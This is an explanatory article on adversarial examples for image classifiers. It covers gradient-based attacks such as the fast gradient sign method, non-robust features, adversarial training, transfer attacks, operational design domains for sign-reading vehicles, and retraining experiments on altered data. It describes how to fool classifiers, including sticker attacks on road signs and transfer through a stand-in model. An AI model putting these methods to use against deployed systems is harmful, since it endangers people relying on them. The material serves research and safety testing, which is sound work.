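# Adversarial examples as evidence about machine and human features, and the realism they need as tests

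## Adversarial examples, features and the conditions a system is designed for

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered or built to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. In the best-known cases, a person sees no difference between a photograph and its altered copy, but an image classifier (a model that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes) labels the original correctly and the copy as something absurd. Researchers study such inputs to find out which patterns a network relies on, and these are often patterns that people do not use. Engineers also use them, along with other artificial inputs, to test whether a product is safe, such as a camera system that reads road signs. An input that is excellent for research may be worthless as a safety test, because a picture that no camera could take is poor evidence of what will happen on a road.

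### Definition and discovery

If a classifier f correctly assigns an image x to class y, an adversarial example is an image x + δ for which f(x + δ) ≠ y, where the change δ stays within a perturbation budget ε. The image is represented as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and the most common kind of budget lets each value change by at most ε, so |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i. Other budgets limit the total distance between the two images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) set the limit at 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. This limit equals eight steps on the 255-step scale that digital images use for brightness.

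The budget is an imperfect substitute for requiring that the right answer stay the same, a condition that is much harder to write down. Bartoldson and colleagues had people label the attacked images that had fooled their best network. From this small study, they estimate that roughly 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their original label, even within a budget of 8/255. Benchmarks still count the network's answers on those images as mistakes.

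Attacks on learned classifiers are older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces them to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) later introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Given a classifier f, an image x and a wrong class l chosen by the attacker, they looked for the smallest change r such that f(x + r) = l and every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they approximated it with a standard numerical optimiser, and they succeeded on every image they tried in every network they studied. They made AlexNet, a well-known photograph classifier, label randomly chosen pictures "ostrich". The average change over 64 examples was about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, or less than two of the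 255 brightness steps. Biggio and colleagues independently developed a similar method in the same year.

These methods depend on gradients. To train a network, a computer works out for each internal weight whether nudging it up or down would lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. The same calculation, carried back as far as the input, gives the effect of each pixel value on the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and moves the pixels so that the loss rises. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, cut this down to a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

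δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Every pixel value moves by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Stronger attacks take many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and clipping the total change to each pixel so that it stays within ε.

### Why tiny changes add up

It is odd that a change too small to see should have so large an effect, and Goodfellow and colleagues explained it with about the simplest model there is. A linear score multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score shifts by ε × m × n, where m is the average absolute weight and n the number of values. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. With an average weight of 0.05 and a budget of 8/255, about 0.0314, the shift is

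0.0314 × 0.05 × 3,072 ≈ 4.8

although each value contributes only about 0.0016. Suppose that a logistic function turns the score into a probability, and that the original picture scores +2.4, which corresponds to 92% for the right class. The altered picture scores −2.4, or 8%.

Random noise of the same size has far less effect. If every weight has magnitude 0.05 and a coin flip decides the direction of each change, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is 0.0314 × 0.05 × √3,072, or about 0.09. The worst direction produces a shift about 55 times as large. Szegedy and colleagues saw the same contrast on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel made one of their small networks misclassify every training image, while Gaussian noise nearly twice as large caused no errors.

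Deep networks are not linear, so the sum is only an approximation for them. The harm done by a single linear step is evidence that the approximation is decent. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a visible change that still leaves the digits easy to read, Goodfellow and colleagues' deep network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. They also followed the attack direction outward from an image and found wrong answers over a broad, continuous range of ε. This counts against the 2013 paper's picture, in which adversarial examples sit in rare "pockets" that random sampling would hardly ever hit. Linearity explains many of the mistakes, though, as they concede, not all of them.

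The sum does not explain why the weights point where they do. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number, and a model can use it if that number correlates with the label. A feature could measure how furry a picture is, or how strongly it contains a faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels that no person would notice. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor the fur over the pattern. Ilyas and colleagues trace adversarial examples to non-robust features, which are predictive patterns that a change within the budget can make count against the right answer, though they allow that there may be other causes.

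### Adversarial training and transfer

Adversarial training penalises a network for relying on patterns that an attacker can flip. At every step, the developer attacks the current network and then adjusts its weights θ to lower the loss on the attacked images. The aim is to minimise over θ the average of max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), where the maximum runs over every δ within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues used this method to cut the error on digits attacked with the fast gradient sign method from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error between 86% and 90%, as the cancellation argument predicts. The problem remains hard even for tiny pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 300 million synthetic images, and it classified 74% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, whereas the best ordinary networks get nearly all the unaltered ones right.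 The usual ten-step attack also makes each round of training take about nine times as much computation, and NIST lists lower accuracy among the drawbacks of adversarial training.

Transfer is the success of an adversarial example made for one model against another. Szegedy and colleagues measured it among six MNIST classifiers and found rates from 2% to 87%. Examples made for the larger of two similar networks fooled the smaller one 20% of the time, while examples made for the smaller fooled the larger 6.6% of the time. Stronger random noise fooled neither network, so these rates are much higher than chance. Models that misclassify the same example also tend to give it the same wrong class. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment, a simple linear classifier agreed with the deep network in 84.6% of the cases where both erred. A quirk of one network would not carry over like this, which suggests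 that at least part of the cause lies in the data the models share. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute transfer to different models learning similar weights, and Ilyas and colleagues attribute it to their learning similar non-robust features. These accounts are closely related, since models that learn the same predictive patterns ought to end up with similar weights. Transfer allows an attacker who cannot inspect a model to attack a stand-in and try the result on the real target.

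### The operational design domain

A safety claim about a vehicle depends on where the vehicle will operate. Engineers call the stated conditions the operational design domain, or ODD. SAE International (2021), a standards body for vehicle engineering, defines the term in its document J3016 as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one of its features, "is specifically designed to function". The conditions can restrict weather, place or time of day, and can require certain kinds of traffic or road to be present or absent. One example in J3016 is a vehicle that works only inside a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

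Some of these limits are measurable. For fog, BSI (2020), the British standards body, recommended the meteorological optical range, in metres: the length of air that reduces a beam of light to 5% of its original strength. (BSI (2025) has since turned that specification into guidance for the international standard that grew out of it, ISO 34503.)

Regulators now use the concept too. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must ensure that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict criteria of credibility. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary of the draft by the law firm Sidley, adds that manufacturers must describe the operational design domain (ODD), including weather and lighting. The draft centres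 on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk.

### One stop sign in four versions

A network will accept any array of numbers of the right size, so an animal classifier given a picture of a car still returns an animal. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, therefore call an input valid only if a person who knows the field can confidently give it one of the task's own labels. Realism is a different property. An input is realistic if the system's own sensors could produce it from a physically possible scene, and a realistic input is in-domain if the scene also meets the conditions of the operational design domain (ODD). An image can look natural without being realistic in this sense, as when a computer adds invisible noise to a photograph.

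Suppose that the ODD of a sign-reading system admits fog down to an optical range of 200 metres.

| Version of the stop sign | Valid? | Realistic? | In-domain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph with invisible adversarial pixel noise | Yes | No | No |
| Sign with stickers on its face | Yes, if still legible | Yes | Yes, unless the ODD excludes altered signs |
| Sign in fog with a range of 250 metres | Yes, if still legible | Yes | Yes |
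| Sign in fog with a range of 80 metres | Yes, if still legible | Yes | No |

The pixel noise is unrealistic because the noise a camera adds is not aimed at the classifier's weights. In the linear example above, a random pattern shifts the score by about 0.09, and changing the answer takes a shift of more than 2.4. Someone who had broken into the link between camera and computer could insert the image, but the sensors would not have produced it.

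Stickers are different because anyone can put them on a sign and the camera will record the result. Whether the altered sign is in-domain depends on how the developer wrote the ODD. The 2020 BSI taxonomy sorts signs by purpose (information, regulation, warning) and by whether they are permanent or temporary, but it has no entry for the condition of a sign's face. A developer who wanted to exclude defaced signs would have to add one. An in-domain input can still be rare. A sticker layout optimised against a network will hardly ever appear unless an attacker puts it there, whereas moderate fog returns every winter. To compare how often the two occur, an engineer needs an operational profile, a probability distribution over the inputs the system will meet in use.

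The denser fog is real but lies outside what the designers promised. If the system misreads the sign there, that is not evidence that it fails within its domain, though it may point to a different fault. Under J3016, an automated driving system has to determine for itself when a change in conditions calls for fallback, such as handing over to a person or coming to a safe stop. A useful test at 80 metres checks whether it did so. The boundary is also imprecise in time, because SAE International notes that a passing change, such as a spell of bad weather, does not necessarily take the vehicle out of its ODD. If the fog gets so thick that nobody could read the sign, the input is no longer valid, because there is no right answer to score against.

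### Probes and tests

An input is a probe when someone uses it to learn how a model works, whether or not it could occur in use. It is a test when someone offers the result as evidence of how the system will behave in use. The same image can be either, depending on the claim it is used to support. Goodfellow and colleagues described probes in 2014 when they wrote of inputs that are "unlikely to occur naturally" and that expose flaws in a model's decision function. Pixel noise makes a very good probe because the experimenter knows exactly what changed and the image looks the same to a person, but it is a weak test of normal operation. Riccio and Tonella consider pixel-level changes more relevant to security testing than to functional testing, because such corruptions seldom arise in the field unless a camera malfunctions.

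Error rates do not carry over from one use of a system to another. The small network of Szegedy and colleagues misclassified 100% of adversarial digits and 0% of noisy ones. The 0% figure is a much better guide for a system that encounters random sensor noise but no attacker. If an attacker can alter the input files, the 100% figure matters a great deal, and adversarial inputs become legitimate tests of security.

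Safety engineers still have reason to use probes. Ryan and McDermid argue in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that people write an operational design domain (ODD) in human terms such as road layout, signage and weather, while a network operates on arrays of numbers, and the conditions that defeat it need not be the ones that make driving hard for a person. They show a piece of street art that an object detector labelled as a bus. A test plan based only on a human description of the road could cover every grade of fog but leave out murals. They propose examining the model to find out where it really works, then refining the description of the domain accordingly. They admit that they do not yet know how feasible this is.

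Even a modest version of the idea supports using probes in safety work to help decide what to test. Suppose adversarial noise reveals that a sign classifier relies heavily on fine texture. Even if nobody has yet observed a failure on the road, the engineers now have a reason to photograph real signs in weather that the ODD allows, through a dirty lens or with the different camera that next year's vehicles will carry, and count how many the classifier gets wrong.

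## Theory: how a predictive feature can be invisible to people

Ilyas and colleagues hold that adversarial examples come from non-robust features. If so, some patterns must predict the label well yet be too faint for people to notice, and their theory explains how that can happen. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) start from geometry instead, asking how much of the space of possible pictures a network confidently assigns to each class.

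### Which features count as useful

Take a task with two classes, and let the label y be +1 or −1. Ilyas and colleagues shift and scale every feature f so that its value f(x) averages 0 over the data and has variance 1, because otherwise anyone could make a feature look more predictive by multiplying it by ten. Write E for the average over the data, Δ for the set of changes within the perturbation budget, and inf for the lowest value that any of those changes can produce. Then:

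- f is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ.
- f is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if E[inf over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ.
- f is a useful, non-robust feature if it is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0.

The product y · f(x) is positive when the feature points to the right class. In the second definition, the attacker picks the most damaging change for each picture. If the average product then drops below zero, the feature points to the wrong class on average.

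Writing out the loss shows why ordinary training cannot tell the two kinds of useful feature apart. Suppose that a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight w, adds up the results and answers with the sign of the total. The simplest loss is minus the average of y times that total, and when the classes are equally common this comes to

−(w₁ · E[y · f₁(x)] + w₂ · E[y · f₂(x)] + …)

Each feature affects this loss only through its usefulness, and δ does not appear in it. The losses that developers use in practice are more complicated, but they also depend only on unaltered pictures, except in adversarial training, where the loss includes δ.

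### A worked example with two features

Ilyas and colleagues study these definitions in a model where each class is a Gaussian cloud of points. The clouds have opposite centres and the same spread. When the features are independent, the best classifier weights each one by its mean divided by its variance.

Suppose feature 1 has mean +1 or −1, depending on the class, and standard deviation 1. Feature 2 has mean +0.2 or −0.2 and standard deviation 0.1. The weights are 1/1 = 1 and 0.2/0.01 = 20. For a picture in the positive class, the total score has mean 1 + 20 × 0.2 = 5 and variance 1 + 400 × 0.01 = 5. The mean is therefore √5 ≈ 2.24 standard deviations above zero, and the classifier is right 98.7% of the time. With feature 1 alone, it would be right 84.1% of the time.

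If an attacker lowers feature 2 by 0.4, the mean score falls by 8, from 5 to −3, and accuracy drops to about 9%. The same shift in feature 1 would lower the score by only 0.4. Under the definitions, feature 2 is more useful than feature 1 on ordinary data (0.89 against 0.71), but with an attack budget of 0.4 its robust usefulness is −0.89, compared with 0.42 for feature 1.

Feature 2 predicts so well because it varies little within each class. The two class centres are only 0.4 apart along feature 2, but that is four of the feature's standard deviations. Along feature 1 they are 2 apart, which is just two standard deviations. Someone who could not see differences smaller than 0.5 would miss feature 2 and have to rely on feature 1, the weaker predictor.

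### The data's metric and the attacker's

Distance can be measured in two ways in this example. Under the attacker's budget, a shift of 0.4 is equally large in every direction. The second metric is based on the data and measures each direction in units of its own spread, so a shift of 0.4 is ten times as large along feature 2 as along feature 1. Ilyas and colleagues prove that vulnerability in their model comes from the mismatch between these two metrics. For a fixed total variance, an attack does least harm when the data vary equally in all directions, because the metrics then agree up to a constant factor.

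Their theorem concerns an attacker who may make a change of any size but pays a price C for size. Each direction with variance s then adds

(1 + 1/(C·s − 1))² − 1

to the loss. With C = 200, the variances of 1 and 0.01 in the example add about 3.01 between them, and almost all of it comes from feature 2. If both variances were 0.505, which leaves the total unchanged, they would add 0.04. One limitation is easy to miss. The loss in the theorem measures how improbable the fitted model finds the altered picture, not how often the classifier errs, and the class means do not appear in the formula. A direction with little variance adds to this loss even if it says nothing about the label. The theorem thus covers the "non-robust" half of the theory better than the "useful" half, for which one needs a calculation like the one above.

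A second theorem describes adversarial training. It leaves the means alone and makes the model act as if the data varied more than they do. Each variance s becomes

s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4)

where λ falls as the budget grows. The value λ = 10 will do for illustration, though it does not correspond exactly to a budget of 0.4. It raises the variance of feature 1 from 1 to 1.19, which hardly matters, and that of feature 2 from 0.01 to 0.137. The weights change from 1 to 20 to about 1 to 1.7.

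| Classifier | Weights of features 1 and 2 | Accuracy on unaltered data | Accuracy after the worst shift of total length 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best on ordinary data | 1 to 20 | 98.7% | 9% |
| Trained adversarially (λ = 10) | 1 to 1.7 | 91% | 70% |
| Feature 1 alone | 1 to 0 | 84.1% | 73% |

Robustness reduces accuracy in this example, but Ilyas and colleagues stress that it need not. They give another data set on which a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust, yet ordinary training still produces a fragile one.

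Adversarial training also changes the direction in which the score rises fastest. The angle between this direction and the line joining the two class centres is 76 degrees for the best classifier and 49 degrees after adversarial training. A third theorem gives a general, worst-case version of this result. Ilyas and colleagues use it to explain why the gradients of adversarially trained networks look more meaningful to people.

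However, the model does not include human perception and uses distance as a rough substitute for visibility. Shifting a whole photograph sideways by one pixel, for example, changes many pixel values, but few people would notice. The theory shows that a pattern can be both small and highly predictive, but experiments on people are needed to determine whether they miss it.

### From the best classifier to a trained network

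The worked example describes the best possible classifier, which training does not necessarily find. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, point out that in some earlier models with linear classifiers and Gaussian data, ordinary and adversarial training converge toward the same boundary, the one with the widest margin. Ordinary training therefore already produces a robust classifier in those models, but it does not do so in real networks.

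Li and Li analyse gradient descent on a small two-layer convolutional network, using artificial pictures made of patches. A few patches carry a strong signal for the class, like a cat's ear, while many others carry a weak signal that looks like noise. They prove that the network mainly learns the weak signal in ordinary training, and that adversarial training suppresses the weak signal and strengthens the strong one.

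Weak signals can win because there are so many of them. Suppose that each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture averages 0.01 above some midpoint in one class and 0.01 below it in the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.1. A single value identifies the class 54% of the time, barely better than a coin. The sum of all of them is almost never wrong, since its mean lies 5.5 standard deviations from zero. Yet a budget of 8/255 is about three times the signal in each value, so an attacker can reverse the whole pattern. (Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are far from independent, which makes the real advantage smaller.)

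The proof depends heavily on its assumptions. Li and Li require the cubes, or some higher power, of the weak signals' strengths to add up to far more than those of the strong signals. If a strong patch is ten times as strong as a weak one, outweighing it takes far more than 1,000 weak patches, and a CIFAR-10 picture has only 1,024 pixel positions. They chose the exponent to simplify the mathematics, and their experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) are consistent with the theorem. The proof shows how ordinary training could come to prefer non-robust features, but saying that it derives this preference from the statistics of real photographs would overstate the result.

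### Odd features that fit the definition

The formal definition admits some features that nobody had in mind. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) looked for useful, non-robust features in a simple task, telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10, starting with the main directions in which those pictures vary. None was a good example, because the finer patterns were less useful as well as less robust. Goh then built such features in two ways. One was to combine many fragile directions, each of little use alone, into a single predictive feature. This is close to what Ilyas and colleagues meant, and to the sum over pixels above.

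In the other, more troubling construction, Goh mixed a robust, useful feature with a fragile one that carried no information. In the worked example, this can be done by adding 100 times a third quantity to feature 1, where the third quantity has mean zero in both classes and standard deviation 0.01. After rescaling, the mixture has a usefulness of 0.58. An attacker who shifts the third quantity by 0.4 moves the unscaled mixture by 40, far more than the signal of 1. The mixture therefore counts as a useful, non-robust feature, even though all of its useful information comes from the robust feature.

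Ilyas and colleagues accept the point about the definition. They answer that such features could not produce their experimental result, in which networks trained on relabelled adversarial pictures learned to classify ordinary ones. An attack on Goh's mixture would reverse only its useless part, so a network trained on the attacked pictures would learn nothing useful. The reply seems right, but it means that the claim depends on the experiments, and no definition yet captures the idea exactly.

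The meaning of "useful" is also open to dispute. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that a truly useful feature should help under several methods of learning. Using Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, they compared networks trained on pictures constructed to hold only non-robust features with networks trained on the originals. The constructed pictures gave 64.5% of the original accuracy under supervised learning, which uses labels, but 7.4% under contrastive learning, which uses no labels and instead matches altered copies of the same picture. Li and colleagues call non-robust features shortcuts specific to one way of learning. But Ilyas and colleagues define usefulness as correlation with the label, and a method that doesn't use labels has no particular reason to learn a pattern whose main value is predicting them. The finding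 narrows what "useful" can mean, but it doesn't show that non-robust features fail to predict labels.

### Perceptual manifolds

Every CIFAR-10 picture is a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions, one for each pixel value. Salvatore and colleagues define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all points, whether or not they look like anything, to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. They sample the set as follows:

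1. Start from random noise, with each value drawn evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Change the picture slightly in the direction that most raises the log-probability of the chosen class.
3. Clip any value that has left the range from 0 to 1.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the probability passes 0.9.

They then measure the dimension of the samples in two ways. One is the participation ratio, which depends on how evenly the samples vary across directions. If the variances along the main axes are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the ratio equals (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …). If ten variances are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is 10. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2.

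The other measure divides each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest. In a set of dimension d, half of these ratios are below 2^(1/d), which is 1.035 for d = 20 and 1.0014 for d = 500. The number of samples needed for a reliable estimate grows exponentially with d, so when d is large the result is only a lower bound.

| Network | Total dimensions | Participation ratio: network | Participation ratio: natural photographs | Nearest neighbours: network | Nearest neighbours: natural photographs |
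|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 | about 150 | about 24 |
| CLIP, small pictures of cats and trucks | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10 to 11 | at least 412 | 21 to 23 |
| CLIP, full-size pictures | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |

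CLIP is an OpenAI model that learned to match pictures with captions. It has no fixed classes, so Salvatore and colleagues collected pictures whose match with a caption such as "a photo of a bedroom" reached 0.6, where the maximum is 1. Natural photographs reach only about 0.3 and white noise about 0.25, so the set excludes typical photographs of the thing described. A caption of random letters gave the same dimension as the meaningful captions. The large dimensions therefore seem to reflect how CLIP responds to optimised noise in general, and they are weak evidence about its concept of a bedroom.

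### Dimension and distance

Salvatore and colleagues propose that adversarial examples exist because these sets fill so much of the space that every picture lies close to every class. They illustrate this with an ellipsoid of d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point to it is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius (the root mean square of its semi-axes). The first term is the distance in the directions that the ellipsoid lacks, and the second is whatever remains to be covered in the directions it has. With D = 3,072 and d = 20, the first term alone is about 509, close to the 512 that separates two random points. With d = 3,060 it is 2. For semi-axes between 6 and 30, they report that the squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid gains dimensions.

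The formula doesn't fully support the argument, because a high dimension brings a set close only if the set is also large. If R is near zero, the squared distance stays near 512 even when d is 3,060. A squared distance of 50 is also too large for an attacker with a budget of 8/255 on each of 3,072 values, which allows at most 3.0. The toy model gets the trend right, but it does not by itself produce adversarial examples.

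For real networks, the main evidence is a comparison of 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks by their accuracy under attack. That accuracy ranged from 0% to over 70%, and the more robust networks had sets of lower dimension. The squared distance from random noise to the set rose from almost nothing for the networks with the highest dimensions to about 600 for those with the lowest. Distances from natural photographs followed the same pattern. A few samples from the lowest-dimensional sets of the most robust networks looked like a horse, a dog or a deer, while samples from ordinary networks looked like noise. The trend appeared even though nobody had trained these networks to reduce the dimension, and Salvatore and colleagues found it again on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

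### What the dimension measures

Strictly speaking, all these sets have the same dimension. If a network gives a picture a probability above 0.9, it also gives more than 0.9 to every sufficiently similar picture, so the set extends in all 3,072 directions around each of its points. The differences are in how the samples spread out, which depends on where the sampling began.

Pure noise varies equally in every direction, so a million samples of it would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, just below 3,072 because of sampling error. The ordinary network's figure, from a data set of that size, is about 3,060. Such a network classifies noise as a cat after only a tiny change, so the samples are still almost entirely the noise they started from. If the starting pictures were plain colours, which vary in only three directions (red, green and blue), the same procedure should give an ordinary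 network a figure near three. For fragile networks, then, the participation ratio largely reflects the fact that small changes are enough, which is what it was supposed to explain. It is more informative for robust networks, where the procedure has to change the noise a lot and the samples end up varying in far fewer directions.

Two of the three researchers had earlier found the opposite trend. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) took random slices through the space of pictures and recorded how many dimensions a slice needed before it reliably contained a confident example of a class. The fewer dimensions the slice needs, the higher the dimension of the class. By this measure, networks with higher-dimensional classes were more robust to random noise and common distortions, while a network trained on shuffled labels, which had learned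 nothing general, had lower-dimensional classes. These results undermine any simple rule that fewer dimensions make a better network, though they don't flatly contradict the later finding, because the tests involved no attacker and the method was different.

The comparison with people is also weak because the "human" figure of 10 to 20 comes from the photographs in a data set, and nobody asked people which pictures they would accept as a cat. People would still recognise a cat in a photograph with faint noise added, so the set of pictures they accept also extends in all 3,072 directions. The two samples also differ in kind, because one consists of photographs and the other of noise that a computer has optimised. The ordinary network confidently labels noise as a cat, which no person would do, but the ratio of 3,060 to 10 does not measure the size of this striking disagreement.

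The results from 18 networks don't show that lower dimension causes robustness. Adversarial training could lower the dimension and raise robustness separately, or the dimension could fall because robustness rose. Testing the causal claim would require training a network for lower dimension without showing it any attacks, then checking whether it had become robust. Salvatore and colleagues also left out networks with gradient masking, which hides useful gradients from attackers, because sampling them would have taken much more computation. For two pairs of network and class, the sampling never succeeded.

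### Whether the accounts compete

Salvatore and colleagues present their theory partly as a correction to Ilyas and colleagues. They argue that if non-robust features were the only cause of vulnerability, one could not explain why robust networks compress their whole perceptual manifold. But Ilyas and colleagues allow for other causes. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), they deny having claimed that adversarial examples cannot be "bugs", and they list high dimensionality among the possible sources. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) had already constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer and from which a new network learns nothing useful.

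The compression is also roughly what we would expect if features were the cause. A network that relies on faint patterns will label noise as a cat once someone adds a faint pattern to it. If adversarial training removes that reliance, the sampling procedure has to produce something much larger, such as an outline, and the samples will probably vary in fewer ways.

In the two-feature example, a typical picture of the negative class lies 0.25 from the boundary of the best classifier and 1 from the boundary of the classifier that uses only feature 1. We can correctly say either that the best classifier puts too much weight on a faint feature or that its positive region comes too close to everything else. But the positive regions of both classifiers are two-dimensional half-planes, so dimension cannot explain the difference in distance, which comes from the weights in this case at least.

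Another explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has internal dimensions, so their directions overlap and activating one disturbs others. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that attacks on small models activate many overlapping features at once, and that the average overlap in non-robust models was about twice that in robust ones. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) treats superposition as a sufficient but not necessary cause of vulnerability, and as an addition to existing explanations.

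*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects this work to non-robust features. Its toy model had to store 100 features, 30 strong and 70 weak, in 20 dimensions. After adversarial training, the model dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every setting tested. The set-up nearly guarantees this result, because the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones and the attack budget was roughly 1, about five times the largest value a weak feature could take. A network facing that attack could hardly have made use of the weak features.

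## Experiments that retrain networks on altered data

In theory a pattern can be both faint and predictive. To test whether networks learn such patterns from real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues altered the CIFAR-10 training pictures so that, as far as they could manage, only certain features still correlated with the labels. They then trained a new network on the altered pictures in the ordinary way and scored it on the original test pictures. They did the same with Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs grouped into nine broad classes such as dogs, birds and insects.

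### The robustified set and its control

Nobody can list the features in a photograph and delete the unwanted ones, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter. Just before its output, the network reduces a picture x to a list of numbers, g(x), and its answer depends only on that list. They processed each training picture x, with label y, as follows:

1. Pick another training picture at random, whatever its class.
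2. Adjust its pixels over 1,000 steps of gradient descent to bring its list of numbers as close as possible to g(x), keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1.
3. Add the result to the new training set with the label y.

The adversarially trained network responds to the finished picture much as it responds to x. Everything else in the picture comes from the random starting picture, which is unrelated to the label y. Features that this network ignores should therefore stop predicting y, as long as the descent does not disturb them.

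The control repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter. The resulting pictures mostly look like their starting pictures, so a person would think most of the labels were wrong.

| Training set and method | Unaltered CIFAR-10 test pictures | Attack of distance 0.25 | Attack of distance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Original, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
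| Robustified, ordinary training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Non-robust control, ordinary training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

The attack sizes are limits on total distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A distance of 0.5 spread evenly over 3,072 values changes each one by about 0.009, or a little over two brightness steps.

Although its training included no attacks, the network trained on the robustified set classified nearly half of the pictures correctly under the smaller attack. The control shows that blending two pictures is not enough to make a network robust. Ilyas and colleagues also tried attacks of up to 2,500 steps and a second loss function, which lowered accuracy by no more than two percentage points. Engstrom and colleagues therefore treat the robustified set as a counterexample to any claim that a standard component of training, such as the optimiser,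 makes networks fragile whatever the data.

Part of the gap between 48.2% and 82.5% is due to overfitting. Under the smaller attack, the network correctly classified 77% of its own training pictures but only 62% of new pictures made by the same procedure. Its accuracy fell further, to 48%, when it was tested on real pictures instead of robustified ones.

### Adversarial pictures with the attack's label

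For the other two sets, Ilyas and colleagues attacked every training picture and relabelled it with the attack's target class. Each attack took 100 steps toward that class on an ordinary network, staying within a distance of 0.5 from the original picture for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet. To a person, the result looks like an untouched photograph with a plainly wrong label.

In one set, each picture's target was a class chosen at random. In the other, the target was always the next class in the list, so every picture of a given class received the same wrong label.

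| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Adversarial pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Adversarial pictures, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

These are accuracies on the original test pictures with their true labels. Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. Restricted ImageNet draws on 203 ImageNet classes, 118 of them dogs, so always answering "dog" would score about 58% if each class contributes equally. Training on either relabelled set doesn't favour that answer, though, because random targets make all labels equally common and fixed targets assign the "dog" label to pictures of some other class.

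The new network did much better than chance on the test pictures, so at least some of what the attack added must also occur in real photographs of the target class. If the attack had exploited only a quirk of the first network, a pattern unrelated to the target class in real photographs, a new network trained on the attacked pictures would have learned that quirk and failed on the test pictures. Accuracy was also well above chance on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that another group collected later, at 55% with random targets and 44% with fixed ones.

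### Why fixed targets are the stronger evidence

When target labels are random, a picture's visible content starts out unrelated to its label, but the attack can shift that content slightly towards the label. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a feature that equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an attack can change by only 0.1. The feature is robust because the attack cannot change its sign. Under random relabelling, its average product with the label is 0, and the attack raises this to 0.1. A network could learn from this small, consistent shift that positive means cat, and would then classify real cats correctly using a robust feature.

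Fixed targets rule this out. Every dog is now labeled "cat", and the attack moves its feature from −1 to −0.9. A network that relied on this feature would learn that negative values mean cat, and would get every test picture wrong.

The two-feature example from the theory shows how a network can succeed anyway. The classes lie 2 apart on the visible feature and 0.4 apart on the faint one. An attack of 0.4 swaps the classes on the faint feature and leaves the visible one almost unchanged. On the relabelled data, the best classifier has a weight of −1 on the visible feature and 20 on the faint one. The visible feature's weight has the wrong sign for ordinary pictures, but the faint feature outweighs this error. For an ordinary picture of the positive class, the score has mean −1 + 20 × 0.2 = 3 and variance 5, so the classifier is right about 91% of the time.

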